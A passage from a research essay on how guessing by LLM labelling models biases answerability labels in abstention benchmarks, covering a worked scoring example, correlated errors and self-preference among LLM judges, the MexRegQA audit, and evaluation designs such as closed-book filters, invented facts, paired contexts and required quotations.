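*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* adopts this view fully and measures sufficiency by the model's success rate. Its method, SuffiCE, trains a model to predict that rate before answering. Training pairs each question with different subsets of the evidence, and the target for each subset is the model's success rate over ten attempts, so the model learns which pieces of evidence affect its success. After training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence in the New Zealand example fell from 0.98 to 0.16 when the date was missing.

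The predictions are useful for deciding when to answer. When Qwen3.5-9B answered only the 30% of MuSiQue cases where its confidence was highest, its accuracy was 56.2% with SuffiCE and 45.3% without it. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model also learned to predict Kimi K2.6's success about as well as Kimi did. Predicted success is the right measure of sufficiency for an assistant, because searching further is wasteful if the model can already supply the missing fact.

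The definition is still unsuitable for an abstention test, because the labels would change with the tested model. On the same MuSiQue cases, the average success rate was 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.43 for Kimi K2.6. The definition also treats a model's failure to read the context correctly as a lack of information in the context. With all three paragraphs included, the text in the New Zealand example contained the complete answer, but Qwen3.5-9B was right in only three of ten attempts, so the context would count as mostly insufficient for that model.

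The source of an answer matters in other settings too. A lawyer or doctor may need an answer they can trace to a document, and a company checking its search system needs to know whether the search found the right passage. In both cases, a correct guess would hide the fact that the supporting passage was missing. A guess could also be out of date, for example when the documents contain a company's current policy and the model learned an old one in training. For these purposes, whether a text is sufficient should depend on what it contains.

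Evaluators can use the two measures together if they keep them distinct. Joren and colleagues combined FLAMe's sufficiency labels with each tested model's confidence to decide when that model should answer. On HotpotQA, when Gemma 27B answered only the questions it was most likely to get right, adding the label improved its accuracy by more than 10% over using confidence alone. On MuSiQue, the label added nothing for the same model. Where the label helped, it must have contained information about the context that the model's confidence did not reflect.

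## How the bias enters the scores of tested models

In an abstention test, if a question is wrongly labelled "sufficient", a model gets credit for a correct guess but not for abstaining. The effect on a model's score depends on which questions are mislabelled and how the model responds to them.

### A worked example

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 500 with sufficient contexts and 500 with insufficient ones. Of the insufficient cases, 200 are guessable. The labelling model gets every sufficient context right, but it also labels 60% of the guessable cases (120) and 5% of the other 300 insufficient cases (15) as sufficient. Its false-sufficient rate is therefore 27% (135 of 500), and its guessing bias is 55 percentage points (60 minus 5).

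Two models take the test. Both answer all the questions with sufficient contexts and get 90% of them right, but they behave differently when the context is insufficient:

- Model A answers every guessable question and gets 90% right. It abstains on 80% of the other insufficient cases and answers the rest wrongly.
- Model B abstains on 95% of all insufficient cases. It gets 90% right on the few guessable questions it answers, and its other answers are wrong.

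A model earns a point only for a correct answer when the label is "sufficient" or for an abstention when the label is "insufficient". With correct labels, models A and B each get 450 points for answers, but A gets 240 for abstentions and B gets 475.

| Labels | Model A | Model B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 69.0% | 92.5% | 23.5 points |
| 135 false "sufficient" labels, placed at random | 67.4% | 79.9% | 12.5 points |
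| 135 false "sufficient" labels, covering 60% of guessable cases | 78.6% | 80.2% | 1.6 points |
| 175 false "sufficient" labels, covering 80% of guessable cases | 82.2% | 76.6% | −5.6 points |

B is much better at abstaining, but the biased labels make the two models look almost equal. If the labelling model passes 80% of the guessable cases, A scores higher than B. The order reverses at about 64%.

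We can see why by looking at one wrong label at a time. A false "sufficient" label on a guessable question gains A 0.9 points on average, because A always answers these questions and is usually right. The same label on another insufficient case costs A 0.8 points, because A usually abstains there. B loses at least 0.9 points in both situations. The total effect is

measured score − true score = s × [ē × d̄ + cov(e, d)]

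Here s, the share of questions with insufficient contexts, is 0.5. For each insufficient case, e is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right, and d is the model's probability of answering correctly minus its probability of abstaining. A bar marks an average over the insufficient cases. The covariance, cov(e, d), is positive when wrong labels tend to fall on questions where d is high.

The first term, the effect of errors placed at random, lowers A's score by 1.6 points and B's by 12.6. Even random errors favour A, because each one penalises abstention and B abstains more often. The covariance term adds 11.2 points to A's score and only 0.3 to B's. This further distortion comes from the correlation between the labelling errors and A's guesses.

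The separate abstention scores are also misleading:

| | A, true | A, measured | B, true | B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention recall | 48.0% | 62.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Over-abstention rate | 0% | 1.9% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Abstention precision | 100% | 95.0% | 100% | 73.0% |

B never abstains on answerable questions, but it appears to abstain on a fifth of them. A developer who relied on this figure might train B to guess more.

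Some evaluators give credit for a correct answer even when the context is insufficient. The true scores are then closer, 87.0% for A and 93.4% for B, because A's correct guesses count. But the ranking is also easier to reverse. With 60% of the guessable cases mislabelled, A scores 85.8% and B scores 80.6%, so A wins without any increase in the guessing bias. This happens because B still loses credit for abstaining on the mislabelled questions, while A gets credit for a correct guess whatever the label.

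The same wrong labels can affect models differently. In the worked example, both models face the same 135 wrong labels, yet A gains 9.6 points and B loses 12.3. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) argues that systematic errors in reference answers written by GPT-5 Mini affect every model equally and so do not distort rankings. It also reports that smaller models rarely outscored leading ones, doing so on fewer than 0.1% of questions. Such cases would suggest that the smaller models were repeating an error in the reference. That check can find errors that strong models reject, but not errors that benefit strong models.

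### Why label errors and guesses fall on the same questions

The bias in A's score depends on how many of the same questions A and the labelling model can guess. The example assumes that they can guess the same 200. Suppose instead that each can guess 200 of the 500 insufficient cases, but not necessarily the same ones. If they overlapped only by chance, they would have 80 in common, and A would score 67.4%, as it does with random errors. With 140 in common, A would score 73.0%, and with all 200 it would score 78.6%.

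They can overlap for several reasons:

- **Same model:** One model does both jobs, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did in the study by Joren and colleagues, so the labelling model and the tested model have the same stored knowledge.
- **Same family:** A developer's models often have training data and methods in common.
- **Shared training data:** Different developers train on much of the same public text, so their models learn many of the same facts.
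- **Sight of the tested answers:** The labelling model reads a tested model's response before it assigns the label, and the response influences it.

Using a different model as the labeller removes only the most obvious source of this bias. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The data covered 71 models on HELM, a public leaderboard, and 349 on a separate leaderboard run by Hugging Face. When two models on HELM were both wrong, they chose the same option about 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, which usually had more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

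Any two test-takers would agree on some errors, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But the rate of agreement also depended on the models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, it was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company, and about 8 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

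Kim and colleagues then used the answers of one model, the judge, as the answer key for other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because errors they shared with it were marked correct. The effect was especially large for some models from the judge's own provider. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low, because they got no credit for correct answers to questions the judge got wrong. Similarly, model B loses credit when it is right about missing information and the labelling model is wrong.

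Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They had nine judges decide whether free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions were correct, without access to the reference answers. They measured similarity using multiple-choice versions of the questions:

κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

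This measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa. c_obs is the probability that two models would choose the same option, and c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models that are equally accurate. Because the measure uses probabilities rather than final choices, two models that only slightly favour different options still count as similar.

Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them. When they controlled for the tested models' accuracy, the relationship was weaker but still present, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

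In a comparison of 130 models, mistakes also became more alike as capability rose, even between models from different developers. These results are correlations, so they do not show what makes the mistakes alike. The judges were not given the correct answers, and they might have been less biased if they had been. A labelling model has one advantage over these judges because it has the context to read.

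Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied text comprehension, which is closer to sufficiency labelling. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence in a pair supports the other, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair.

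Kohli expressed this as an effective number of independent votes:

n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ̄]

With k = 9 judges and an average correlation between their errors of φ̄ = 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 2.18. On the 319 pairs where all nine gave the same label, that label was wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators rejected. The models' most common shared mistake was wrongly labelling pairs as contradictions, not supplying missing support. The result therefore shows that models can share labelling errors, but not that guessing bias caused them.

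*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers weaker evidence about training data. It compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data as one cause, along with similar fine-tuning and architecture. But the error was the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so errors can correlate even without shared training data. For example, two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

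Shared correct memories can contribute to guessing bias, as shared mistakes can. Two models that correctly remember where Chris Columbus was born can both fill the gap in the *Home Alone* passage. Kim and colleagues deliberately excluded agreement on correct answers, since accurate models should agree on those. In an abstention test, however, a shared correct memory can lead the labeller to mark an insufficient passage "sufficient" and the tested model to make a guess that this label rewards.

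### When the labelling model sees the answers

A tested model's response can influence the label even if the labelling model could not answer the question on its own. If the response confidently cites the context, the labelling model may try to justify it.

*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) studied a task where a system decides whether two records describe the same thing. It found signs that judges tended to rationalise the system's decision when they saw it next to the evidence. Of the judges tested, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed best with people when it did not see the decision, but was also the most sensitive to seeing it. A judge's accuracy when the decision is hidden is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists suggestion when the decision is shown.

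Gold labels written by people can carry the same bias if the labellers see a model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, and others saw none. Workers who saw suggestions adopted many of them and generally felt more confident. The models scored significantly higher when they were graded against these workers' labels.

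The task was subjective, so the suggestions may have had more influence than they would on a judgement about whether a text gives a date. But the risk is similar when it is unclear whether a text contains enough information to answer a question.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output more than the quality of that output warrants. Researchers have studied it mostly in models that judge responses. A labelling model that sees only the question and context cannot favour its own writing, but it can still share stored knowledge with the tested model.

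Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen on 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

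A low rank is better, so a positive number means that the writer ranked its own answer more favourably. The average was 1.22 positions (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight models favoured their own answers. Revealing the names made the effect slightly smaller. In simulated patient consultations, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

Because all the judges ranked the same answer, its quality cannot explain the difference. But the measure only compares models with one another, so it does not show whether the model that wrote the answer or the other judges were closer to a doctor's opinion. A model may also rank its own answer higher because the answer reflects what it learned about good treatment. If what it learned is wrong, the answer and the grade will contain the same mistake, even if the model does not recognise its own writing.

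The preference extends to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared judges from four open model families, and no judge graded its own output. In pairwise comparisons, a family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. The result held after accounting for human preferences, although the human labellers agreed with each other only moderately.

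A judge's bias toward its own model family is difficult to measure because a good model deserves support from every judge. The obvious method is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, but Awuni and colleagues show that this mostly measures how good the families are. By that method, Qwen's bias was 16 points and Yi's was about zero. When the researchers instead compared different judges' support for the same family, both were 7.6 points. Judges also found text from their own family easier to predict, and accounting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%, which suggests, but does not prove, that familiarity contributes to the bias.

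Difficult questions can also make a judge appear to show self-preference when it doesn't. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a judge that accepts its own wrong answer may be unable to tell that the answer is wrong. Self-preference should therefore be measured as how much more often the judge accepts its own wrong answers than equally bad answers from a similar model. However, errors caused by difficulty alone still matter for a tested model's score.

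In an abstention test, errors by the response judge add to those in the labels. In the worked example, A gives wrong answers to 12 of the 120 guessable questions that the labelling model wrongly marks as sufficient. If the response judge makes the same errors as A and accepts those answers, A gains another 1.2 points. Changing the judge can therefore change a comparison. In Mohammadi's pilot, one model's 0.10 lead disappeared under another judge.

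### Whether a better judge would help

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that a better model cannot solve the problem. Their premise is that a claim needs a connection to observations, which they call warrant. A database query can provide an observation, but another language model's assessment is only another generated claim. If a system treats that assessment as an observation, the original claim looks better supported without any new information about the world.

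The "Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing" states that circular justification is unavoidable when a system treats the outputs of agents and tools as the same kind of claim, accepts tool outputs as observations regardless of where they come from, and lets model-generated claims affect which claims it accepts. Replacing the model with a stronger one changes none of these conditions. Dietz makes a similar point about evaluation, comparing a model that judges its own answers with a fifth-grader grading their own essays.

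If every label is correct, e is zero for every case in the formula and the measured score equals the true score, even if the labelling model and the tested model are identical. A better but imperfect labelling model can also reduce the bias. If it passes only 10% of the guessable cases instead of 60%, A scores 69.6% and B scores 89.3%, close to their true scores.

The reply is right about accuracy, and the theorem doesn't show otherwise. Romanchuk and Bondar don't measure labelling errors, and they describe their result as architectural rather than empirical. The theorem also applies only to systems that don't distinguish between sources of information, and an evaluator who checks a labelling model's output against independent human labels does distinguish between them.

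Their argument still holds only for how we know that the labels are accurate. A fifth-grader might grade an essay perfectly, but we could not tell from the grade. Asking a second fifth-grader may not help much if both learned the same mistake, and the evidence on shared errors suggests that models often have. The argument's distinction between tools helps because a program that finds a quotation in the context has checked that the text contains it, whereas a model that says the quotation answers the question has made another judgement.

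A new labelling model that is stricter about what the text contains will label fewer questions as answerable when their answers can only be guessed. But if the model is better only because it knows more, it may be able to guess more answers, which gives it more chances to make this mistake.

### The MexRegQA audit

*Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, by Hu, Wang and Zhou, shows how much false "sufficient" labels can affect comparisons. It audits 192 benchmark questions in Mexican Spanish, nearly all about Mexican financial regulation. The original evaluation counted a question as "covered" if the search returned at least one passage above a similarity threshold, so a search score had in effect labelled the context sufficient. Of the 192 questions, 135 were covered and the search found nothing for 56. The researchers excluded the remaining question because of a fault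 in the collection of texts.

The AI agents that checked the covered questions ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A separate agent checked each of the 16 questions that both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-27B had failed. For the other 119, an agent decided whether the passages contained all, some or none of the facts in the reference answer.

| Result of the audit | Covered questions |
|---|---|
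| Full evidence | 98 |
| Partial evidence | 13 |
| No evidence | 22 |
| Set aside as defective | 2 |

Thirteen of the 16 joint failures were among the 35 questions without full evidence. For example, the search had found notices for the wrong date for several questions about an interest rate. The models' answers matched the passages but were marked wrong. Of the other three joint failures, one had an outdated reference answer and two were defective questions.

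The errors also raised some scores. On nine questions without evidence in the documents, at least one model answered correctly from memory, and the evaluation counted the answer as grounded in the documents. In most of these cases, the model's answer included a note that the fact came from outside the supplied texts.

Hu and colleagues compared eleven models in all 55 pairs, first on the 135 covered questions and then on the 98 with full evidence. They used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If two models are equally good, each should be right on about half of these. Fourteen comparisons were statistically significant on the 135 questions, and none of those fourteen were on the 98.

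Ten of the fourteen involved Claude Fable 5, which had been significantly better than every other model. For instance, Fable 5 got 12 questions right that Qwen3.6-27B got wrong, and Qwen got one right that Fable 5 got wrong. The audit removed all 13 of these questions, and the two models had identical results on the rest. Fable 5's advantage over Qwen therefore came entirely from questions with incomplete evidence or other defects.

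No two models differed significantly on the 98 remaining questions, but the questions were too easy to show whether the models are equally good at reading documents. Seven of the eleven models got all 98 right, and the lowest score was 95. A model would have had to miss at least six to differ significantly from one with a perfect score. The eight comparisons the researchers had planned in advance were also non-significant on both question sets. However, when the researchers added back the 13 questions with partial evidence, Llama 4 Maverick did significantly worse than Qwen3.6-27B, so the conclusion depends partly on where the agents drew the line between full and partial evidence.

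In a separate comparison that allowed the models to abstain, Fable 5 led a Claude Sonnet model by 11 points on the covered questions. The lead was highly significant, but it disappeared on the questions with full evidence. The researchers attribute Fable 5's extra wins to differences in when the models abstained on questions with defective evidence. Model A catches up with model B in the same way in the worked example, although the false labels in this comparison came from a similarity threshold rather than a model's guesses.

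The audit's own labels may be circular. Claude models were tested and also served on the panel that judged responses, and Claude agents assigned the sufficiency labels after seeing the tested answers. The agents examined two models most closely, and an agent that knew both had failed might have been more willing to decide that the evidence was missing. After the audit, both models scored 98 out of 98. That result could come from accurate labels, if both models read well, or from labels influenced by the judges' verdicts.

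Nobody has validly checked the sufficiency labels by hand. The co-author's unsuccessful rating exercise covered only whether answers matched the reference. One test supports the "full evidence" labels. Ten of the models answered 16 to 36 of the 98 questions correctly without the passages and 95 to 98 with them, so the passages clearly contained useful information. But this test did not cover the questions that the agents labelled as lacking evidence, where knowledge of the models' failures was most likely to have influenced the labelling.

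The tested answers could also have pushed the agents in the other direction. Another set of model-assigned labels, also unchecked by people, covered 314 responses to the 35 questions without full evidence. According to these labels, 38% of the responses claimed that the text supported an answer it did not contain. An agent that trusted such a response might have labelled the evidence complete. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they should have hidden the tested models' results from the agents and that they did not run a blind audit.

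### When models can answer almost everything from memory

For the 56 questions where the search found nothing, the researchers told the models to answer anyway. Fable 5 got 50 right, or 89%. Claude Sonnet 5 got 39, Qwen3.6-27B got 25 and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, got 19. Without the ten questions about American or international rules, Fable 5 still got 40 of 46 right.

If a labelling model and a tested model can each guess 89% of the insufficient cases, there must be an overlap of at least 78% of the cases that both can guess. This is true even if the models come from different companies and learned from different texts, so choosing a labelling model from another family cannot reduce the overlap below that level.

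The labels also have to become more accurate as more cases become guessable, or the bias will grow. If the number of guessable cases in the worked example doubles from 200 to 400, the labelling model can pass only 30% of them, instead of 60%, to keep the number of false labels on guessable questions at 120. If all 500 insufficient cases become guessable and the labelling model still passes 60%, Model A, which answers every guessable question, has a true score of 45.0%, while B's remains 92.5%. The measured scores are 72.0% for A and 65.4% for B. It no longer matters which of the insufficient cases are mislabelled, because A can guess all of them.

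Newer labelling models may improve quickly enough to prevent this, but the grading test of GPT-5 and the reading test of GPT-5.2 gave conflicting evidence.

How much the models can recall still depends on the subject of the test. The 56 questions concern published regulations, which the models may well have seen in training. They would recall much less about a company's internal documents, although they could still guess that the company follows the usual practice.

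## Evaluation designs that keep guesses out of the labels

Telling a labelling model to ignore what it already knows removes only some of its guesses. Evaluators can remove more by choosing questions the model can't guess, by building contexts whose labels they already know, or by controlling what the model sees and how it must justify a label.

### Removing questions that models can already answer

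Jain and Garimella ran a closed-book filter before they compared labelling methods on their eleven test sets:

1. GPT-4o answers each question without the context.
2. A second model compares this answer with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or unclear.
3. The researchers remove every question that GPT-4o answered correctly.

| Test set | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
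| HotpotQA | 7,405 | 2,291 | 69% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 12,576 | 5,672 | 55% |
| MuSiQue-Ans | 2,417 | 1,489 | 38% |
| MuSiQue-Full | 4,834 | 3,022 | 37% |
| BBC, Yelp and Reddit | 756 | 723 | 4% |
| SQuAD 2.0, BanditQA, QA2 and FaithEval | 6,068 | 6,068 | 0% |

They kept every question in a test set if it had no reference answers, which probably explains the last row. FaithEval may therefore still contain guessable questions, such as one asking for another word for the Earth's upper mantle. Some of the false "sufficient" labels on that benchmark may come from guesses.

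A filter can catch correct guesses as well as stored knowledge. In *RECON*, Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi (2026) wrote 1,604 questions about 24 long case files on invented crimes, patients and financial dealings. Three models, two from OpenAI and one from Google, tried every question without the files, and the researchers removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two models answered correctly. Because the cases were invented, the models could not have learned the facts beforehand and must have guessed from the wording or the answer options.

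One attempt per question misses many lucky guesses. If a model has to guess which of two films came out first, a single attempt removes about half of such questions, and the model can still guess half of the rest correctly the next time. With four independent attempts, only about 6% of these questions would remain.

The result also depends on which models do the filtering. Under the two-out-of-three rule, a question stays if only one model can answer it, and that model might be the one that later assigns the labels. The filter should therefore always include the labelling model and remove any question that model can answer.

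Adding the tested models to the filter makes the comparison fairer but can remove most of the questions. Suppose five models can each answer 40% of the questions closed-book, and the filter removes every question that any of them can answer. If all five can answer the same 40%, the filter leaves 60% of the questions. If the sets they can answer overlap only by chance, it leaves 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

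Checking how well a filter worked is hard. Moharir and colleagues measured closed-book accuracy of 5.7% on the remaining questions, but they call this figure biased downwards because they had used the same models to filter the questions.

Filters also go out of date. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of AI agents that search the web, tested six models on four fixed benchmarks without search tools. With four attempts per question, the models answered an average of 38.9% correctly. In a related test, Kimi-K2.5 answered 19.7% of the questions and its successor, Kimi-K2.6, answered 25.5%. A filter run with the older model would have left in questions that the newer one can answer.

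A model may answer different questions correctly when given the wrong text than when given no text. When *LiveBrowseComp* let agents search a collection that lacked the supporting documents, their average score was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% closed-book. Misleading documents seem to have drawn the agents away from answers they knew. Joren and colleagues found that insufficient text can also help, because a model may need only one fact from the text to recall the rest. An evaluator can catch these cases by running the filter again with the insufficient context included.

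Even a perfect filter leaves an unrepresentative set, because it removes questions about well-known subjects, so the results apply only to the questions that remain. If a labelling model wrongly accepts 10% of the cases it can't guess and 30% of those it can, its false-sufficient rate would be 10% on the filtered set but about 24% on a benchmark like the original HotpotQA, where GPT-4o could answer 69% of the questions.

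### Using facts that models have not learned

Evaluators can write unfamiliar questions instead of removing familiar ones. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which examines how models treat more and less trustworthy sources, uses a program to generate documents about plausible but fictional people and things. If a model repeats a specific fact about one of them, it must have found the fact in the documents. Evaluators can use the program to produce a fresh set once models have learned the old one.

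Moharir and colleagues used a program to set every fact in their case files and used language models only to turn the facts into prose. The program also recorded which entries each answer depends on, so an evaluator could remove one of those entries and know that the context lacked information needed for the answer.

Invention prevents recall, but the 190 questions that the filter removed show that it does not prevent guessing. It also has a statistical cost, because questions about the same invented world are related. Each case file has an average of 58.9 questions in the filtered set, and the correlation between scores within a file is about 0.07. The sample is therefore less informative than it looks by a factor of

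1 + (58.9 − 1) × 0.07 ≈ 5.1

so the 1,414 remaining questions carry about as much information as 280 independent ones.

Altering real texts takes less work than inventing new ones. For *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped names and other entities in 2,391 questions and their evidence. The researchers then built three sets of documents for each question, one with the answer, one without it and one with conflicting evidence. They assume that models can't answer the altered questions from memory.

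Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, found that altering a fact before deleting it does not make models answer less often. One of their texts describes the singer Camila Cabello, who was born in Havana, and states that her native language is Spanish. An altered version says it is Catalan. When they deleted the sentence about her native language and asked what it was, Llama 3.3 70B answered "Spanish", despite being told to use only the text. Across all texts of this kind, the model answered 32.2% of the time after they deleted a true fact and 33.1% after they deleted an altered one.

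The alteration did change how often such answers were marked correct. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained three small models only on answerable questions, which made them much more likely to answer. The models' answers matched the deleted fact in 21–32% of cases when the fact was true, and in about 1% when it had been altered. Altering facts therefore stops a tested model from getting credit for a remembered answer, but a labelling model may still call the text sufficient because it remembers the original fact. Replacing the singer's name with an invented one would keep the model from using that memory.

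Very recent facts are a third option. *LiveBrowseComp* built its own test from them in four steps:

1. The researchers collected events from six databases that are constantly updated, covering news, films, video games, software flaws, sport and earthquakes.
2. They discarded widely reported events, events whose main facts were available more than 90 days earlier, and any whose answer might still change.
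3. Annotators wrote questions that take several searches to answer and depend on at least one fact from the past 90 days.
4. Other people checked the answers, looked for older sources that would give them away, and tried to solve the questions. If any of three solvers succeeded within 30 minutes, the question was too easy and the researchers dropped it.

This produced 335 questions. Every model scored below 2% on them closed-book, compared with 20–44% on an older benchmark, BrowseComp. With search tools, the models scored 28–43%, compared with 51–77% on BrowseComp. People solved about the same share of both sets (31% and 30%), so the models' lower scores were not simply due to the new questions being harder to research. The models' ranking also changed. GLM 5.1 beat DeepSeek v3.2 on BrowseComp (68.0% to 51.4%) but scored lower on the new questions (33.9% to 37.6%).

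*LiveBrowseComp* tests search agents, but an evaluator could adapt the method to answerability by supplying all the documents behind each question except the recent one. The method takes a lot of skilled work, and the questions are useful only for a short time. By December 2026, the facts are at least six months old, and newer models may have learned some of them.

News may also be easier to guess than it seems. *ContinuousBench* (2026), which studies what models learn from a new body of text, tested two models on its questions without training them on that text. They scored about 1% on one collection but 9.6% and 14.1% on the news collection. Private documents, such as a company's unpublished policies, stay unfamiliar to models while they remain private, but outsiders can't check the labels.

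### Pairing contexts with and without the decisive fact

Evaluators don't need a model to assign the answerability label if they start with a context that is sufficient to answer the question and make a second version without the decisive fact. Zhang and colleagues made 3,344 such pairs. If a question needed several passages, they replaced one of them with an irrelevant passage. For the other questions, Qwen3-32B rewrote the text to remove the answer, and two postgraduate students checked whether the new version was insufficient.

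The students kept 762 of 1,000 rewrites from one source and 791 of 1,000 from another, so between a fifth and a quarter of the model's deletions were unusable. Without the check, those deletions would have produced wrong labels.

In one good pair, the question is when Massachusetts first required children to be educated in schools. The full text mentions "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852". The shorter version leaves out the state and the year, and the rest of the text is about 20th-century Supreme Court cases. A model can still recall 1852, but it can't work out the year from the shorter version.

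Each pair also shows how often a tested model answers correctly when it should abstain. Zhang and colleagues call this leakage:

leakage = P(y⁻ = C)

Here y⁻ is the response to the insufficient context, and C means it is correct. The over-answering rate also includes wrong answers. Averaged by model family, leakage ranged from 5.8% for Olmo to 14.7% for Llama, and over-answering ranged from 14.6% to 59.7%. The researchers attribute leakage to stored knowledge, but a correct answer can also come from luck or clues in the remaining text.

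The same pairs can test a labelling model. The evaluator has it label the two versions in separate sessions and counts the pair as correct only if both labels are right. A model that calls everything sufficient would get half of the contexts right but none of the pairs. If the labelling model calls both versions of a pair sufficient, the evaluator knows to check that question for a guess.

Pairing matters even more if the evaluator trains the labelling model. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer or abstain, using multi-passage questions for all the sufficient examples and single-passage questions for all the insufficient ones. The model then answered 63.4% of the insufficient multi-passage cases and abstained on 61.7% of the sufficient single-passage ones. It seems to have learned to recognise a question's source instead of checking whether the text was sufficient. Training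 on both versions of each question largely prevented this.

Deleting a fact doesn't always make it impossible to infer. Zhang and colleagues instructed Qwen3-32B to check the text sentence by sentence and keep any that did not mention the answer. Qwen kept the sentence about Cabello's birth in Havana because it doesn't mention Spanish. Llama 3.3 70B then inferred that she was born in Cuba, where the official language is Spanish, which required no prior knowledge of the singer. The passage about rail lines in Victoria has a similar weakness because it still names the companies that run the trains.

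Multi-passage questions may be especially vulnerable to lucky guesses. After training on answerable questions alone, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 52.8% of the multi-passage questions with insufficient context, compared with 12.7% of the single-passage ones. Some of the multi-passage questions compare two people or films, so a blind guess is often right.

A reviewer who only confirms that the original sentence is gone will miss such clues. Asking reviewers to answer the question from the shorter text and explain how they did it works better. Evaluators can also replace the names with invented ones and ask a model the question again. If it still answers correctly more often than chance, the text probably contains a clue.

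Even a well-made pair has an artificial gap. A real search may miss several documents at once or return a page about a different person with the same name. A labelling model that handles neat deletions well may do worse on these search failures.

### Requiring a quotation for every fact

When evaluators have to label real search results, they can't create the gaps themselves, but they can demand evidence for each label:

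1. Before seeing the context, a person lists the facts that a definite answer requires.
2. The labelling model copies the words from the context that establish each fact.
3. A program checks that every quotation appears in the context exactly as written.
4. If a quotation is missing or fails the check, the label is "insufficient".
5. If all of them pass, a person or another model decides whether they establish the listed facts.

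If the labelling model must quote its evidence on the *Home Alone* question, it can quote the words that name Chris Columbus as the director, but it has nothing to quote for his country of birth. A remembered answer is therefore no longer enough for the label "sufficient". Requiring quotes also catches invented details, such as the executives that a model named in its answer about Hilton.

String matching proves that the words are in the text, but not that they are enough to answer the question. The sentence that misled GPT-4o about who owns the rail lines in Victoria would have passed step 3.

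Moharir and colleagues found that search-based systems answered only 20.6% of questions correctly even when the heading of every needed entry appeared word for word in the retrieved text, which suggests that the systems can find text without understanding it. The researchers could trust that the evidence was complete because their program had recorded which entries each answer required. For ordinary documents, a person or a model has to write that list, and a model may leave out a fact that seems too obvious to need support.

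Exact matching can also produce errors. The headings in the case files included the day, time, type of entry and author, but only 93% of the needed entries had a unique heading, so a match could point to the wrong entry. The researchers also had to leave two memory systems out of this check because they paraphrase what they store.

A strict quotation rule can also reject fair inferences, such as using Ali's train journey to work out which country he lives in, because no sentence in the text names the country.

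### Using labelling models from other families

A labelling model from a different family may not share the mistakes particular to the tested model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in the evaluation of long reports in *DoGMaTiQ*. Their system writes questions that a good report on a topic should answer, and a second system scores each report by how many of them it answers.

They applied it to 59 report-writing systems, ten of which used a method called Crucible that ran on Llama. When Llama also wrote the questions, those ten formed a separate group with inflated scores. The group disappeared when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions. Li and colleagues expect a similar group to appear if Crucible ran on Claude.

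They also compared the resulting rankings with one based on questions written by people, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. τ was 0.319 with Llama's questions and 0.734 with Claude's, but part of this gain may have come from Claude writing better questions. When the comparison was with a ranking for which people had also scored the reports, τ was 0.505 for both models. Changing the family removed a visible distortion, but the evidence that it improved the overall ranking is mixed.

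Models from different companies can make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

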